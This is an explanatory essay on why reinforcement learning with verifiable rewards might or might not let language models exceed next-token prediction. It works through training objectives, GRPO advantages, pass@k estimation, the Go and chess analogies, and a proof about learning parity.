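# Why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can exceed what next-token prediction teaches a language model

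## How next-token prediction and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards train a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers to problems that a computer program can mark right or wrong, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. It comes late in training, after a much larger stage in which the model learns to predict the next piece of existing text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the first models to use RLVR successfully and reports that the rest of the industry soon followed.

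Researchers broadly agree that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises scores, but they disagree about why. Some think that by trying answers and having them checked, a model can find solutions that its training text never taught it. Others think RLVR mostly makes the model reliably produce what it could already produce occasionally. Much of the dispute is about what each kind of training pushes the model towards and how to measure what a model can do.

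### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, so that the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text get high probability. The quantity to minimise is the next-token loss:

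$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big(\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Here x is a text from the training distribution 𝒟, x_t is its t-th token, and x_{<t} are the tokens before it. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the actual next token, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

*Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) states as a theorem the standard result that a model's loss, averaged over the whole distribution of text, equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the text's distribution to the model's. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. The model with the lowest possible loss therefore matches the distribution of the text exactly.

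Suppose a question appears 1,000 times in the training text, followed by a popular wrong answer 900 times and the right answer 100 times. The loss-minimising model gives the wrong answer 90% of the time, and its loss on this question is about 0.33. A model that gave the right answer 90% of the time would be far more useful, but its loss would be about 2.08, because the loss depends on how often each answer appears in the text and not on whether it is correct. Likewise, if a brilliant solution follows the question once in 1,000 times, the loss-minimising model produces it on average once in 1,000 attempts.

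Real models only approximate this copy. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists enough data, a sufficiently expressive network and effective optimisation as requirements for convergence. A model must also assign probabilities after passages that never occur in its training text, where it extrapolates, sometimes well and sometimes badly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that the pretraining objective leads to errors even when the text contains none. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. *HALoGEN* (2025) traced models' false statements back to the pretraining text and considers both kinds of error. The text may contain an incorrect fact that the model copied, or it may contain neither the correct fact nor an incorrect one, in which case the model has overgeneralised.

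After pretraining alone, a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a model given a question about the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers therefore often fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and responses, still by next-token prediction, before any reinforcement learning. Some skip that stage, as DeepSeek did with its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Here, "base model" means the model before the reinforcement learning under study, so in some experiments it has only been pretrained and in others it has also been fine-tuned.

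### One step of RLVR

A training step starts with a batch of problems as prompts. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of complete responses, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the responses differ. Each response is called a rollout and includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before its final answer.

A program then checks every rollout. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must find the sum of all primes below 20. The program extracts the model's marked final answer, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. When the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the function on several inputs and returns 1 only if every output is correct. Some developers also give partial credit for passing some of the tests, or a small extra reward for correct formatting. These checks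 don't evaluate the reasoning that led to the result.

Finally, an optimiser changes the parameters so that rewarded rollouts become more probable, and the updated model generates the next batch. Lambert describes runs that repeat the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses each example once or twice.

In symbols, the goal is to maximise the expected reward, which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write as follows:

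$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big(r(x,y)\big), \qquad r(x,y)\in\{0,1\}$$

Now x is a prompt from the training problems, y is a rollout, r is the reward, and π_θ is the model, which reinforcement learning calls a policy. Since the reward is either 0 or 1, the expected reward J is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems. Any model that always answers correctly maximizes J, whether it can reach each answer by one line of reasoning or many, while the next-token loss is lowest only when the model matches the distribution of the text.

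The checker is an ordinary program, and one cannot differentiate through it to find out how an answer should change. The policy gradient gets around this. It rests on the identity ∇π = π∇log π, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that one can estimate from samples:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big(r(x,y)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

RLVR samples an answer, computes the parameter change that would make its tokens more probable (∇log π), multiplies that change by the reward, and averages over many samples. Next-token prediction uses the same ∇log π term, so in this plain form RLVR amounts to next-token prediction on the correct answers that the model has just written.

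Next-token prediction trains a model on tokens from existing text, while RLVR trains it on tokens it writes itself. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites next-token prediction as a policy gradient in which the token in the text earns a reward of one divided by the probability the model gave it, and every other token earns zero. The division exactly cancels the token's low probability, so the model gets a full update towards the token even if it gave that token a one-in-a-million chance. RLVR can't reinforce a correct answer with the same probability until the model happens to write it.

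### Scoring a group of rollouts

Raw rewards of 0 and 1 make for noisy updates. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the model does on the prompt anyway, and to reinforce a rollout only so far as it beats that estimate. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the baseline from the other rollouts for the same prompt. DeepSeek's researchers scored the rollouts there with a trained reward model; in RLVR the automatic checker takes its place. For rollout i, the score, or advantage, is

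$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the number of rollouts in the group and std is their standard deviation.

If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the correct rollout and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. (*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses this convention, dividing by the group size to compute the standard deviation. Dividing by one less gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.) Every token receives its rollout's advantage, so a muddled step in a solution that reaches the right answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

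This formula gives rare successes a large weight. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 rollouts per question. With a 0/1 reward, a single correct rollout among 64 would get an advantage of about +7.9, and each of the others would get about −0.13. Some researchers regard the division by the standard deviation as a bias and leave it out. Lambert points out that this gives up some of the emphasis on problems the model has only just managed to solve.

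When all the rewards in a group are equal, every deviation from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation so that the advantages are zero instead of an undefined 0/0. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes one such version. A problem that the model always or never solves therefore contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about 94% of groups of 64 rollouts contain no correct one, so that problem usually contributes nothing either. Many developers therefore filter the training problems in advance. According to Lambert, they typically keep those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

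GRPO also limits how far training moves the model. It uses PPO's clipping rule, which stops pushing a token's probability in the desired direction once it has moved too far that way from its value when the model wrote the rollouts. The original version also penalizes KL divergence from a reference model, usually the starting model. Many later RLVR runs have dropped this penalty to let the model move further.

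Researchers often compare RLVR with two simpler procedures. Rejection fine-tuning samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model on them by next-token prediction. It discards wrong answers, whereas GRPO makes them less probable. Distillation trains the model by next-token prediction on answers written by a stronger model, which can include solutions the model would not produce itself.

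### Measuring what a model can do

A single attempt at a problem shows little about a model that answers differently each time. The standard measure in this field is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 handwritten programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples.

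One could estimate pass@k by drawing k answers to each problem and looking for a correct one, but the result would jump about from one trial to the next. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n of answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers from the n that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five answers, and 56 of them include neither correct one. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. This formula, from Chen and colleagues, is unbiased if the n answers are independent draws from the model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses this condition because evaluators sometimes violate it. Chen and colleagues also show that a simpler calculation, which uses the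 observed success rate of 0.2 to get 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average.

At k = 1 the measure is average accuracy, so a user can judge from it how far to rely on one answer. As k grows, it depends less on how often the model solves a problem and more on whether it solves it at all. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) illustrates this with two hypothetical models and three problems. The first model solves the problems with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. At k = 1 the first model scores 53% and the second 13%. At k = 20 the second leads by 84% to 67%, because the first almost never solves its hard problem and gains nothing from solving the easy ones repeatedly. At k = 100 the second is close to 100%, and the first is still at about 70%.

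This is why Yue and colleagues use large k, from 128 up to 1,024, to estimate the boundary of what a model can solve. They do not offer it as a measure of practical usefulness, since someone still has to recognise the correct answer among the k samples. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score if an oracle that knew the tests picked the best sample. The score also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's choices are. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100.

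No finite number of samples, k, gives the exact boundary between the problems a model can and cannot solve. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will still fail all of 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time, so a problem may be missing from the solvable set (the problems a model solves at least once within a stated number of samples) only because the model was unlucky. If k is too large, the boundary stops being meaningful. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Saying that a language model "can" solve a problem therefore has to mean that it can do so within a feasible number of attempts.

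### Three senses of "exceed"

The claim that RLVR lets a model exceed what next-token prediction taught it can mean at least three things, and each requires different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the trained model exceeds its usual output, meaning that it answers correctly more often than the base model does. A higher pass@1 is enough to establish this.

A stronger claim is that the trained model can solve problems that the base model can't solve in any feasible number of attempts. To support this, researchers must find problems that the trained model solves but the base model fails even with hundreds or thousands of samples, and report how many samples they used. They usually use pass@k at large k, but critics dispute what it measures, particularly in mathematics, where a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning.

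The third claim is that the model exceeds what humans have written by producing a solution no person had found. A test set of solved problems can hardly show this, because someone already knows the answers.

Either of the last two claims can be true without the other. A small model might learn through RLVR to solve a school problem that it had previously failed a thousand times. It would then exceed its own earlier ability, but any schoolteacher could still solve the problem. A strong base model might write an original proof once in a hundred attempts. If RLVR then made it write that proof every time, the result would be new to mathematics, but the base model could already produce it.

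## The argument that imitation has a ceiling and exploration can pass it

The argument that RLVR can teach a model things its text did not has three premises:

1. Next-token prediction rewards a model for giving high probability to what people wrote, whether or not it is correct.
2. Sampling answers and checking them creates training data that nobody wrote.
3. Reinforcing the successes changes the model, so its next samples differ from its earlier ones and can include solutions it would practically never have produced before.

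If all three hold, repeating the loop could carry a model past its own starting ability and eventually past what people have written.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Suppose a hard problem needs two unusual steps, and the base model takes each one independently once in 1,000 attempts. Both appear together once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone would make almost no progress. But the training set may also have easier problems that need only one of the two steps. Success on those makes each step more common, and once the model takes each step half the time, a quarter of its attempts at the hard problem contain both. Without these increases, sampling and checking would only search slowly through answers the base model already gives.

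### The case for learning from experience

Reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) make one of the best-known versions of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that imitating people reproduces many human abilities competently, but doubt that it can produce superhuman ability in many important fields, partly because good human data in mathematics, coding and science is running out, and partly because that data doesn't include theorems nobody has found. They want agents to generate their own data by acting and observing the results, since such data improves as the agent does.

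Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning by interacting with the proof checker. This is premise 2 on a large scale, though the count doesn't show how different the new proofs were from the human ones.

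Silver and Sutton also write of an "impenetrable ceiling", but they attribute it to rewards based on human judgment rather than to imitation. If a human rater scores an action before anyone sees its consequences, the agent can't learn strategies that the rater undervalues. They prefer "grounded" rewards from the environment, such as exam results for a tutoring program or the measured strength of a new material.

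RLVR meets this standard only in part. Unit tests run the program, and a proof checker verifies every step. But on a mathematics problem with a stored result, the model is rewarded for matching an answer somebody already had, even if it is free to reach that answer by a new route. Silver and Sutton warn that training a model to match expert answers can pass on the experts' mistakes. They suggest that an agent trained on the experts of 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms, and that getting beyond those terms took experiments.

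### The analogy with Go

Advocates often point to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Its training resembled that of today's language models. DeepMind first trained it on thousands of expert games, then had it improve by playing against versions of itself. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's move 37 was one that Google estimated a human would have played with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A program that only imitated people would play it about that often, but AlphaGo had also learned from winning and losing.

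Move 37 is weaker evidence for premise 3 than it looks. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is rare, but it would turn up in a feasible number of samples. AlphaGo added the evaluation that this rare move was good. In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, to which Google gave the same odds, and won, so a human can also find a move that is very unlike ordinary human play.

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, is a better example because it used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program began with random play and within three days won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) reports that it played 4.9 million games in training, rediscovered many standard human strategies and found new ones. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who was not involved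 in the work, told the magazine that for a learner that imitates humans, "the best you can do is learn to imitate humans".

AlphaGo Zero differed from its predecessor in several ways, so the match alone doesn't show that dropping the human games made it stronger. *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two training methods under controlled conditions on a small 9×9 board. One program learned by reinforcement alone, while another first imitated games by the top 100 players and then continued with reinforcement learning, under a KL penalty that kept it close to the imitator. The program trained without human games won every game against a pure imitator. It won 66% of its games against the program trained with both methods when that program's KL penalty was weak, and 92% when the penalty was stronger.

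So the tie to the human games caused much of the harm. Han and colleagues accept that, with no penalty and unlimited training, both programs could end up playing equally well. They thought language models would need the penalty to keep from drifting into gibberish that still earned reward. Many developers of RLVR have since dropped the penalty, which makes this experiment less relevant to current practice.

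In a much smaller test on a language model, they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to pick out perpendicular vectors in multiple-choice questions. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score on new questions from 89% to 93%. When the model first imitated a set of bare answers, the same reinforcement learning left it at 80% on new questions, although it got every training question right. It had learned to answer without writing out any steps, so there was no reasoning left to reinforce. This suggests that the kind of text a model imitates can limit later exploration, but the evidence comes from one easy task.

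Go also has advantages that language lacks. Somebody wins every game, even when both players place stones at random, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from at once. Random tokens, by contrast, almost never solve a mathematics problem. Han and colleagues put a typical vocabulary at about 40,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁴⁶⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, and they consider reinforcement learning from scratch infeasible in natural language for this reason. In practice, exploration in language therefore starts from a model already trained by imitation.

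Self-play also supplies an opponent that is always about as strong as the learner, whereas in RLVR developers have to select problems of the right difficulty. AlphaGo Zero also used a search that looked ahead through possible replies to improve on its network's first choice, and training then moved the network towards the search's results. Ordinary RLVR has no such search to supply better moves.

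The rules of Go define winning exactly. Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing systems never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. Mathematics and programming are the uses of language most like Go in having precise rewards, so success there would not automatically extend to history or law.

### Next-token prediction already trains on whole sequences

A common explanation of the difference is that pretraining optimises one token at a time, while reinforcement learning optimises the whole answer. This is a mistake about the loss. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithms add up:

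$$\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \log P_\theta(x)$$

Lowering the summed next-token loss is the same as raising the probability of complete texts. For example, if a model gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the token losses are 0.69 and 1.61. They sum to 2.30, which is the loss for giving the whole text a probability of 0.1.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that later tokens draw on the network's earlier computation through attention, the mechanism by which a model uses previous tokens. Training therefore shapes the computation at an early token partly by how useful it is for predicting later ones.

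The real differences lie in who wrote the sequences, how much each one counts and what happens to failures:

| Training method | Who wrote the sequences | Weight of each sequence | Effect of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction on human text | People | The same for every occurrence | The model learns to copy it |
| Rejection fine-tuning | The model | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | None, because it drops out of the data |
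| RLVR with GRPO | The model | Its reward compared with the rest of its group | It becomes less probable |

During next-token prediction, the model always continues a passage that somebody else wrote, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. In RLVR, it continues its own text. If it makes a mistake early on and still finds the right answer, the reward reinforces the recovery as well.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

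Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it, though Premise 1 might seem to imply otherwise. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list picked 89 and 97, multiplied them and wrote "8633, 89, 97". A model that reads from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. Multiplying large primes is easy but factoring their product is extremely hard, so predicting the list takes far more skill than writing it.

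Much ordinary text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and predicting it from the methods section requires knowing how nature behaves. People spend days writing a passage that the model must predict immediately, token by token. They also make mistakes, and someone who can predict a writer's mistakes may understand the subject better than the writer does. The next-token loss therefore keeps rewarding improvement well past human ability.

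This refutes the claim that the objective itself limits a model to human level. It doesn't refute premise 1, because in the list of primes the text matches the correct answer. When the two differ, the loss still rewards predicting the text. In Yudkowsky's own comparison, an actress who can predict your errors isn't as error-prone as you are, but she still makes them when she plays you.

Training also doesn't always produce the abilities that a loss rewards. Yudkowsky says that GPT models will not learn to factor large numbers through next-token prediction, however much the loss would reward it. One commenter on his post argues that Yudkowsky has shown only that the training task is prediction, which few would deny, not that the resulting model is a predictor rather than an imitator. We can't tell from the loss function how a trained network works inside.

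A model trained on every chess game ever played between people, and no others, may need a superb understanding of chess to predict the world champion's next move. But when it plays, it will choose the moves a champion would choose, including the bad ones, so a program trained to win should beat it.

A defender of prediction can answer that records often state the result before the moves. One could then prompt the model with a record that says White won, and it should play White better. Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect for an ideal predictor:

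$$P(\text{move}\mid \text{White wins}) = P(\text{move})\times\frac{P(\text{White wins}\mid \text{move})}{P(\text{White wins})}$$

Suppose people play a brilliant move 1 time in 10,000, and it raises White's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. A prompt saying that White won then raises the model's chance of playing the move from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The effect would probably be even smaller in real games, because human players may not know how to follow up the move.

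Reinforcement learning can repeat the step. If the model trains on the games it won and plays again, the odds of the brilliant move double once more. If the other moves kept winning half the time, the model would play the brilliant move more than half the time after 14 rounds. This illustrates premise 3, although the move must first turn up by chance, which takes thousands of games at these odds.

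Yudkowsky's argument also makes it harder to credit RLVR with new abilities. If predicting text can build skills beyond those of the writers, a pretrained model may have skills that don't show in its ordinary output. RLVR could then lead the model to produce answers better than any human text simply by getting it to use what it had already learned in pretraining.

### Models that outplay the players they learned from

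Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran a real version of the chess case. They call it transcendence when a model earns a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its data. In their idealised setting, k experts are equally likely to answer any given question, so the model with the lowest loss copies the average of their answer distributions. Its expected reward is then the average of theirs:

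$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

Here R is the expected reward, f_i is the i-th expert and f̂ is the model. An average can't exceed its largest term, so a model that samples directly from the distribution it learned can't have a higher expected reward than the best expert, which proves the imitation ceiling for this kind of sampling.

Lowering the sampling temperature gets a model past the ceiling on imitation by concentrating its output on its most probable answers. Zhang and colleagues show that this amounts to a majority vote among the experts. If every player finds the best move 60% of the time and the other 40% of moves are scattered over many different blunders, a plain imitator also finds the best move 60% of the time, while a model that always picks the most common move finds it every time.

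Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers, with 50 million parameters, on human games from the chess site Lichess. The training data contained only the moves and results, with no board and no rules. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their data. The third did not surpass the players in its data, which the researchers attribute to less variety in the games. They found that moves in common positions did vary less as the rating limit rose.

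Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Low temperature raised the expected chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders. The models were trained on games between ordinary amateurs and played somewhat better than those players, but still at amateur level. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

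A majority vote also fails when the majority is wrong. In the earlier example, where a popular wrong answer outnumbers the right one nine to one in the training text, a model at a temperature near zero is always wrong, because low temperature can only strengthen the answer that is already most likely. A checker can distinguish the two answers however often each appears, so RLVR could reinforce the right one until the model nearly always gave it.

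The theorem also assumes that each expert is equally likely to answer each question, but real writers choose their subjects. Suppose a chemist and a historian each get 90% of questions right in their own field and 20% in the other's. If each writes only about their own field, a model that simply imitates them scores 90% in both, while each expert averages 55% across the two fields. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways for a model to surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. The chess models are a case of denoising, and the chemist and historian illustrate selection. Generalization would matter most for this dispute, because it involves a model succeeding where none of its sources could.

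### Tasks that require something new

A different limit concerns originality. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) devised four small tasks in which a model must produce strings that follow a hidden rule and don't appear in its training data. In the simplest, "sibling discovery", each string names two children and then their parent. In another, the model must find triangles in a network of connections it has learned. In the other two, it must list links that form a circle or a line when put in the right order. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, original and different from one another.

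Sibling discovery has the same structure as a pun, whose writer has to think of the punchline first even though it comes last. Likewise, the easy way to write a triple is to choose the parent first and then pick two of its children. Next-token training discourages this. When the model has to predict the parent, both children are already in its context, so it can look up what they have in common. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a "Clever Hans" cheat, borrowing an older name for exploiting clues in the part of the answer already shown. Because the cheat predicts the parent perfectly, training doesn't teach the model to choose a parent in advance.

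It must then learn to predict the second child directly from the first, which takes far more data. With 10 parents and 100 children each, there are 1,000 links between parents and children but 99,000 ordered pairs of siblings. The loss still covers whole sequences, so with enough data the model with the right distribution has the lowest loss. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows.

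Their experiments support this. The 2-billion-parameter model Gemma mostly repeated its training data when fine-tuned by next-token prediction. It scored nearly five times higher on the sibling and triangle tasks with "teacherless" training, in which it also learns to predict all tokens of the string at once without seeing the earlier ones. Diffusion models, which fill in all the tokens together over several steps, also scored up to five times higher than models trained by next-token prediction. Teacherless training helped a smaller transformer little or not at all. Outputs also became more varied when each training example began with a random string of characters, even if the model then always chose the most probable token.

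None of these remedies is reinforcement learning, because they all train the model on the same fixed examples, without any reward. The experiments therefore support the view that next-token prediction has limits, but they don't show that RLVR can overcome them. Nagarajan and colleagues make no claim about how well reinforcement learning would do, and they doubt that methods designed to improve a single answer will make a model's output more original or varied.

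### What would support or refute each premise

By definition, the next-token prediction loss rewards a model for matching what people wrote. Whether this creates a ceiling that matters in practice is an open question. If a model trained only on human text, with no reward and no machine-written solutions in its data, regularly solved problems that none of its sources could, that would be evidence against a ceiling. Evidence for one would be a kind of problem that reinforcement learning solved but on which next-token prediction from the same starting point made no progress. Theorists have proved such a result for one artificial task, computing the parity of a string of bits.

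RLVR almost trivially creates data nobody wrote, since nearly any long solution a model samples is a new string of words. This novelty matters only if the correct rollouts contain methods that are missing from the training text. Researchers can rarely establish this for a large model, because its training text is too big to search for every equivalent of an idea, but they can in small experiments where they control all the data. If training on the same number of human-written solutions gave equal gains, the novelty of the model's own solutions would not explain the gains.

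Of the three premises, the claim that reinforcement carries a model to new solutions is the easiest to test. Researchers can compare which problems the base and trained models solve at large k. They can also sample many answers from the base model once, train on the correct ones, and compare the result with a run that uses the same amount of compute but samples new answers after each update. If the single round did just as well, the changing samples would have contributed nothing. If later stages of the resampling run kept solving problems that all earlier stages had failed, that would support the premise.

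Showing that RLVR takes a model past human knowledge would also require evidence that reinforcement learning, rather than pretraining or a long search, was the deciding factor in results such as the recent mathematical discoveries by AI systems.

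## A proof that reinforcement learning can succeed where next-token prediction stalls

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study a task simple enough that they can calculate the effect of each training stage. After millions of examples of next-token prediction, the model is still guessing. A short run of reinforcement learning then brings it to perfect accuracy. Every training text in the main setting is correct, so the model isn't failing because it copied human mistakes.

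### Two ways to write the same answer

The model receives a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and must output their product, known as the parity. The parity is +1 if the string contains an even number of −1s and −1 otherwise.

A short training text gives the input and then the answer. A long one gives the input and then its running products, the last of which is the answer. For the input +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the short text continues with −1 and stops, while the long text continues with +1, −1, +1, +1, −1 and stops. A fraction p of the texts are long. Tsilivis and colleagues mostly study small p, which they consider a natural model of the internet, where worked solutions to a hard problem exist but are rare.

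The short form is hard to learn because flipping any one bit flips the answer. A model that uses 49 bits out of 50 still does no better than chance. A network usually learns by finding a partial pattern and improving on it, and here no partial pattern helps. Theorists believe that neural networks need a number of examples that grows exponentially with d. The difficulty is finding the right parameters from examples, since even a small, shallow transformer can represent the parity function.

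The long form is easy because each new token is the previous one multiplied by the next input bit. The model only has to learn which bit to use and how to multiply two signs.

### Why the trained model guesses

Since next-token prediction teaches the model to match the frequencies in its training text, it writes a long answer with probability p and a short one with probability 1 − p. Its long answers are correct, and its short answers are guesses that are right half the time. If we sample from the model, its accuracy is

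$$p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

or 62.5% when p = 0.25.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, does worse. A long answer begins with the first input bit, x₁, and a short guess equals x₁ half the time. The first token is therefore x₁ with probability p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2, which is more than one half, so greedy decoding outputs x₁ first.

The model must then continue or stop. Of the total probability (1 + p)/2, long answers account for p, and short guesses that happened to equal x₁ account for (1 − p)/2. Dividing by the total gives

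$$P(\text{continue with } x_1x_2 \mid x_1) = \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad P(\text{stop}\mid x_1) = \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

Continuing is more probable than stopping only if 2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3. At p = 0.25, the probability of continuing is 0.4 and that of stopping is 0.6, so under greedy decoding the model copies the first input bit, stops, and is right half the time. Above one third, greedy decoding follows the long form to the end and is always right. The threshold is below one half because the short guesses are split between +1 and −1, so only half of them match the long answer's first token and add to the probability of stopping at the second.

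Below the threshold, then, the model can do the whole calculation without error, but greedy decoding never uses it.

### Keeping only the correct answers

The simplest remedy is STaR, an algorithm that repeats rejection fine-tuning in rounds, each time with new answers from the updated model. All the long answers pass the check, but only half of the short ones do. The share of long answers in the next round's training data is therefore

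$$p' = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = 2\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds of a long answer double each round. If p starts at 0.25, two rounds raise the odds from 1/3 to 2/3 to 4/3, and p rises to 0.40 and then 0.57. One round is enough to pass the threshold and make greedy decoding perfect.

If only 1% of the texts are long, it takes six rounds:

| Round | Share of long answers | Sampled accuracy | Greedy accuracy |
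|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 51.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 53.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 13.9% | 57.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 62.2% | 50% |
| 6 | 39.3% | 69.6% | 100% |

The sampled accuracy shows that the model had been using the same method more and more often before round six. With the greedy accuracy alone, it would look as if a new ability appeared suddenly in that round.

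Running the checker on the original training texts would not have helped, because the short texts are all correct. The short form fails only when the model generates it. Sampling therefore adds information about which of the two forms this model can produce correctly.

The example also supports the premise that fresh samples matter. Starting from p = 0.01, a single round of filtering raises the share of long answers to only about 2%, even with unlimited samples. Later gains come from sampling the updated model again.

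The number of rounds needed grows slowly as long texts become rarer. If one text in a million were long, 19 rounds would be enough. But the first round would need about a million samples to produce one long answer on average, so the number of samples needed grows much faster than the number of rounds.

### What the theorems assume

The calculation so far assumes that the model matches the text's frequencies, never learns to compute parity in one step and makes no errors in the long form. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that all three assumptions hold approximately for a simplified model, a chain of linear classifiers that choose the output tokens one after another. The first classifier receives only the input bits. The later ones also receive the earlier output and the products of the latest output token with each input bit.

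The first theorem covers next-token prediction trained by stochastic gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, for p below 3/4. With high probability, the trained model writes a correct long answer with probability close to p and a correct short one with probability close to (1 − p)/2. Greedy decoding fails when p is below 1/3 and succeeds when it is above. The number of training steps needed is polynomial in d, 1/p and the inverse of the permitted error.

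The second theorem applies STaR to such a model, with p below 1/3 and a checker that verifies every step of a long answer as well as the result. The share of long answers then follows the doubling rule, with an error that can also roughly double each round, so the initial error must be small compared with p/(1 − p). Greedy decoding becomes perfect after on the order of log((1 − p)/p) rounds. Total training remains polynomial in d if p shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/d. The guarantee no longer holds if long texts are exponentially rare, which is an example of how coverage limits exploration in general.

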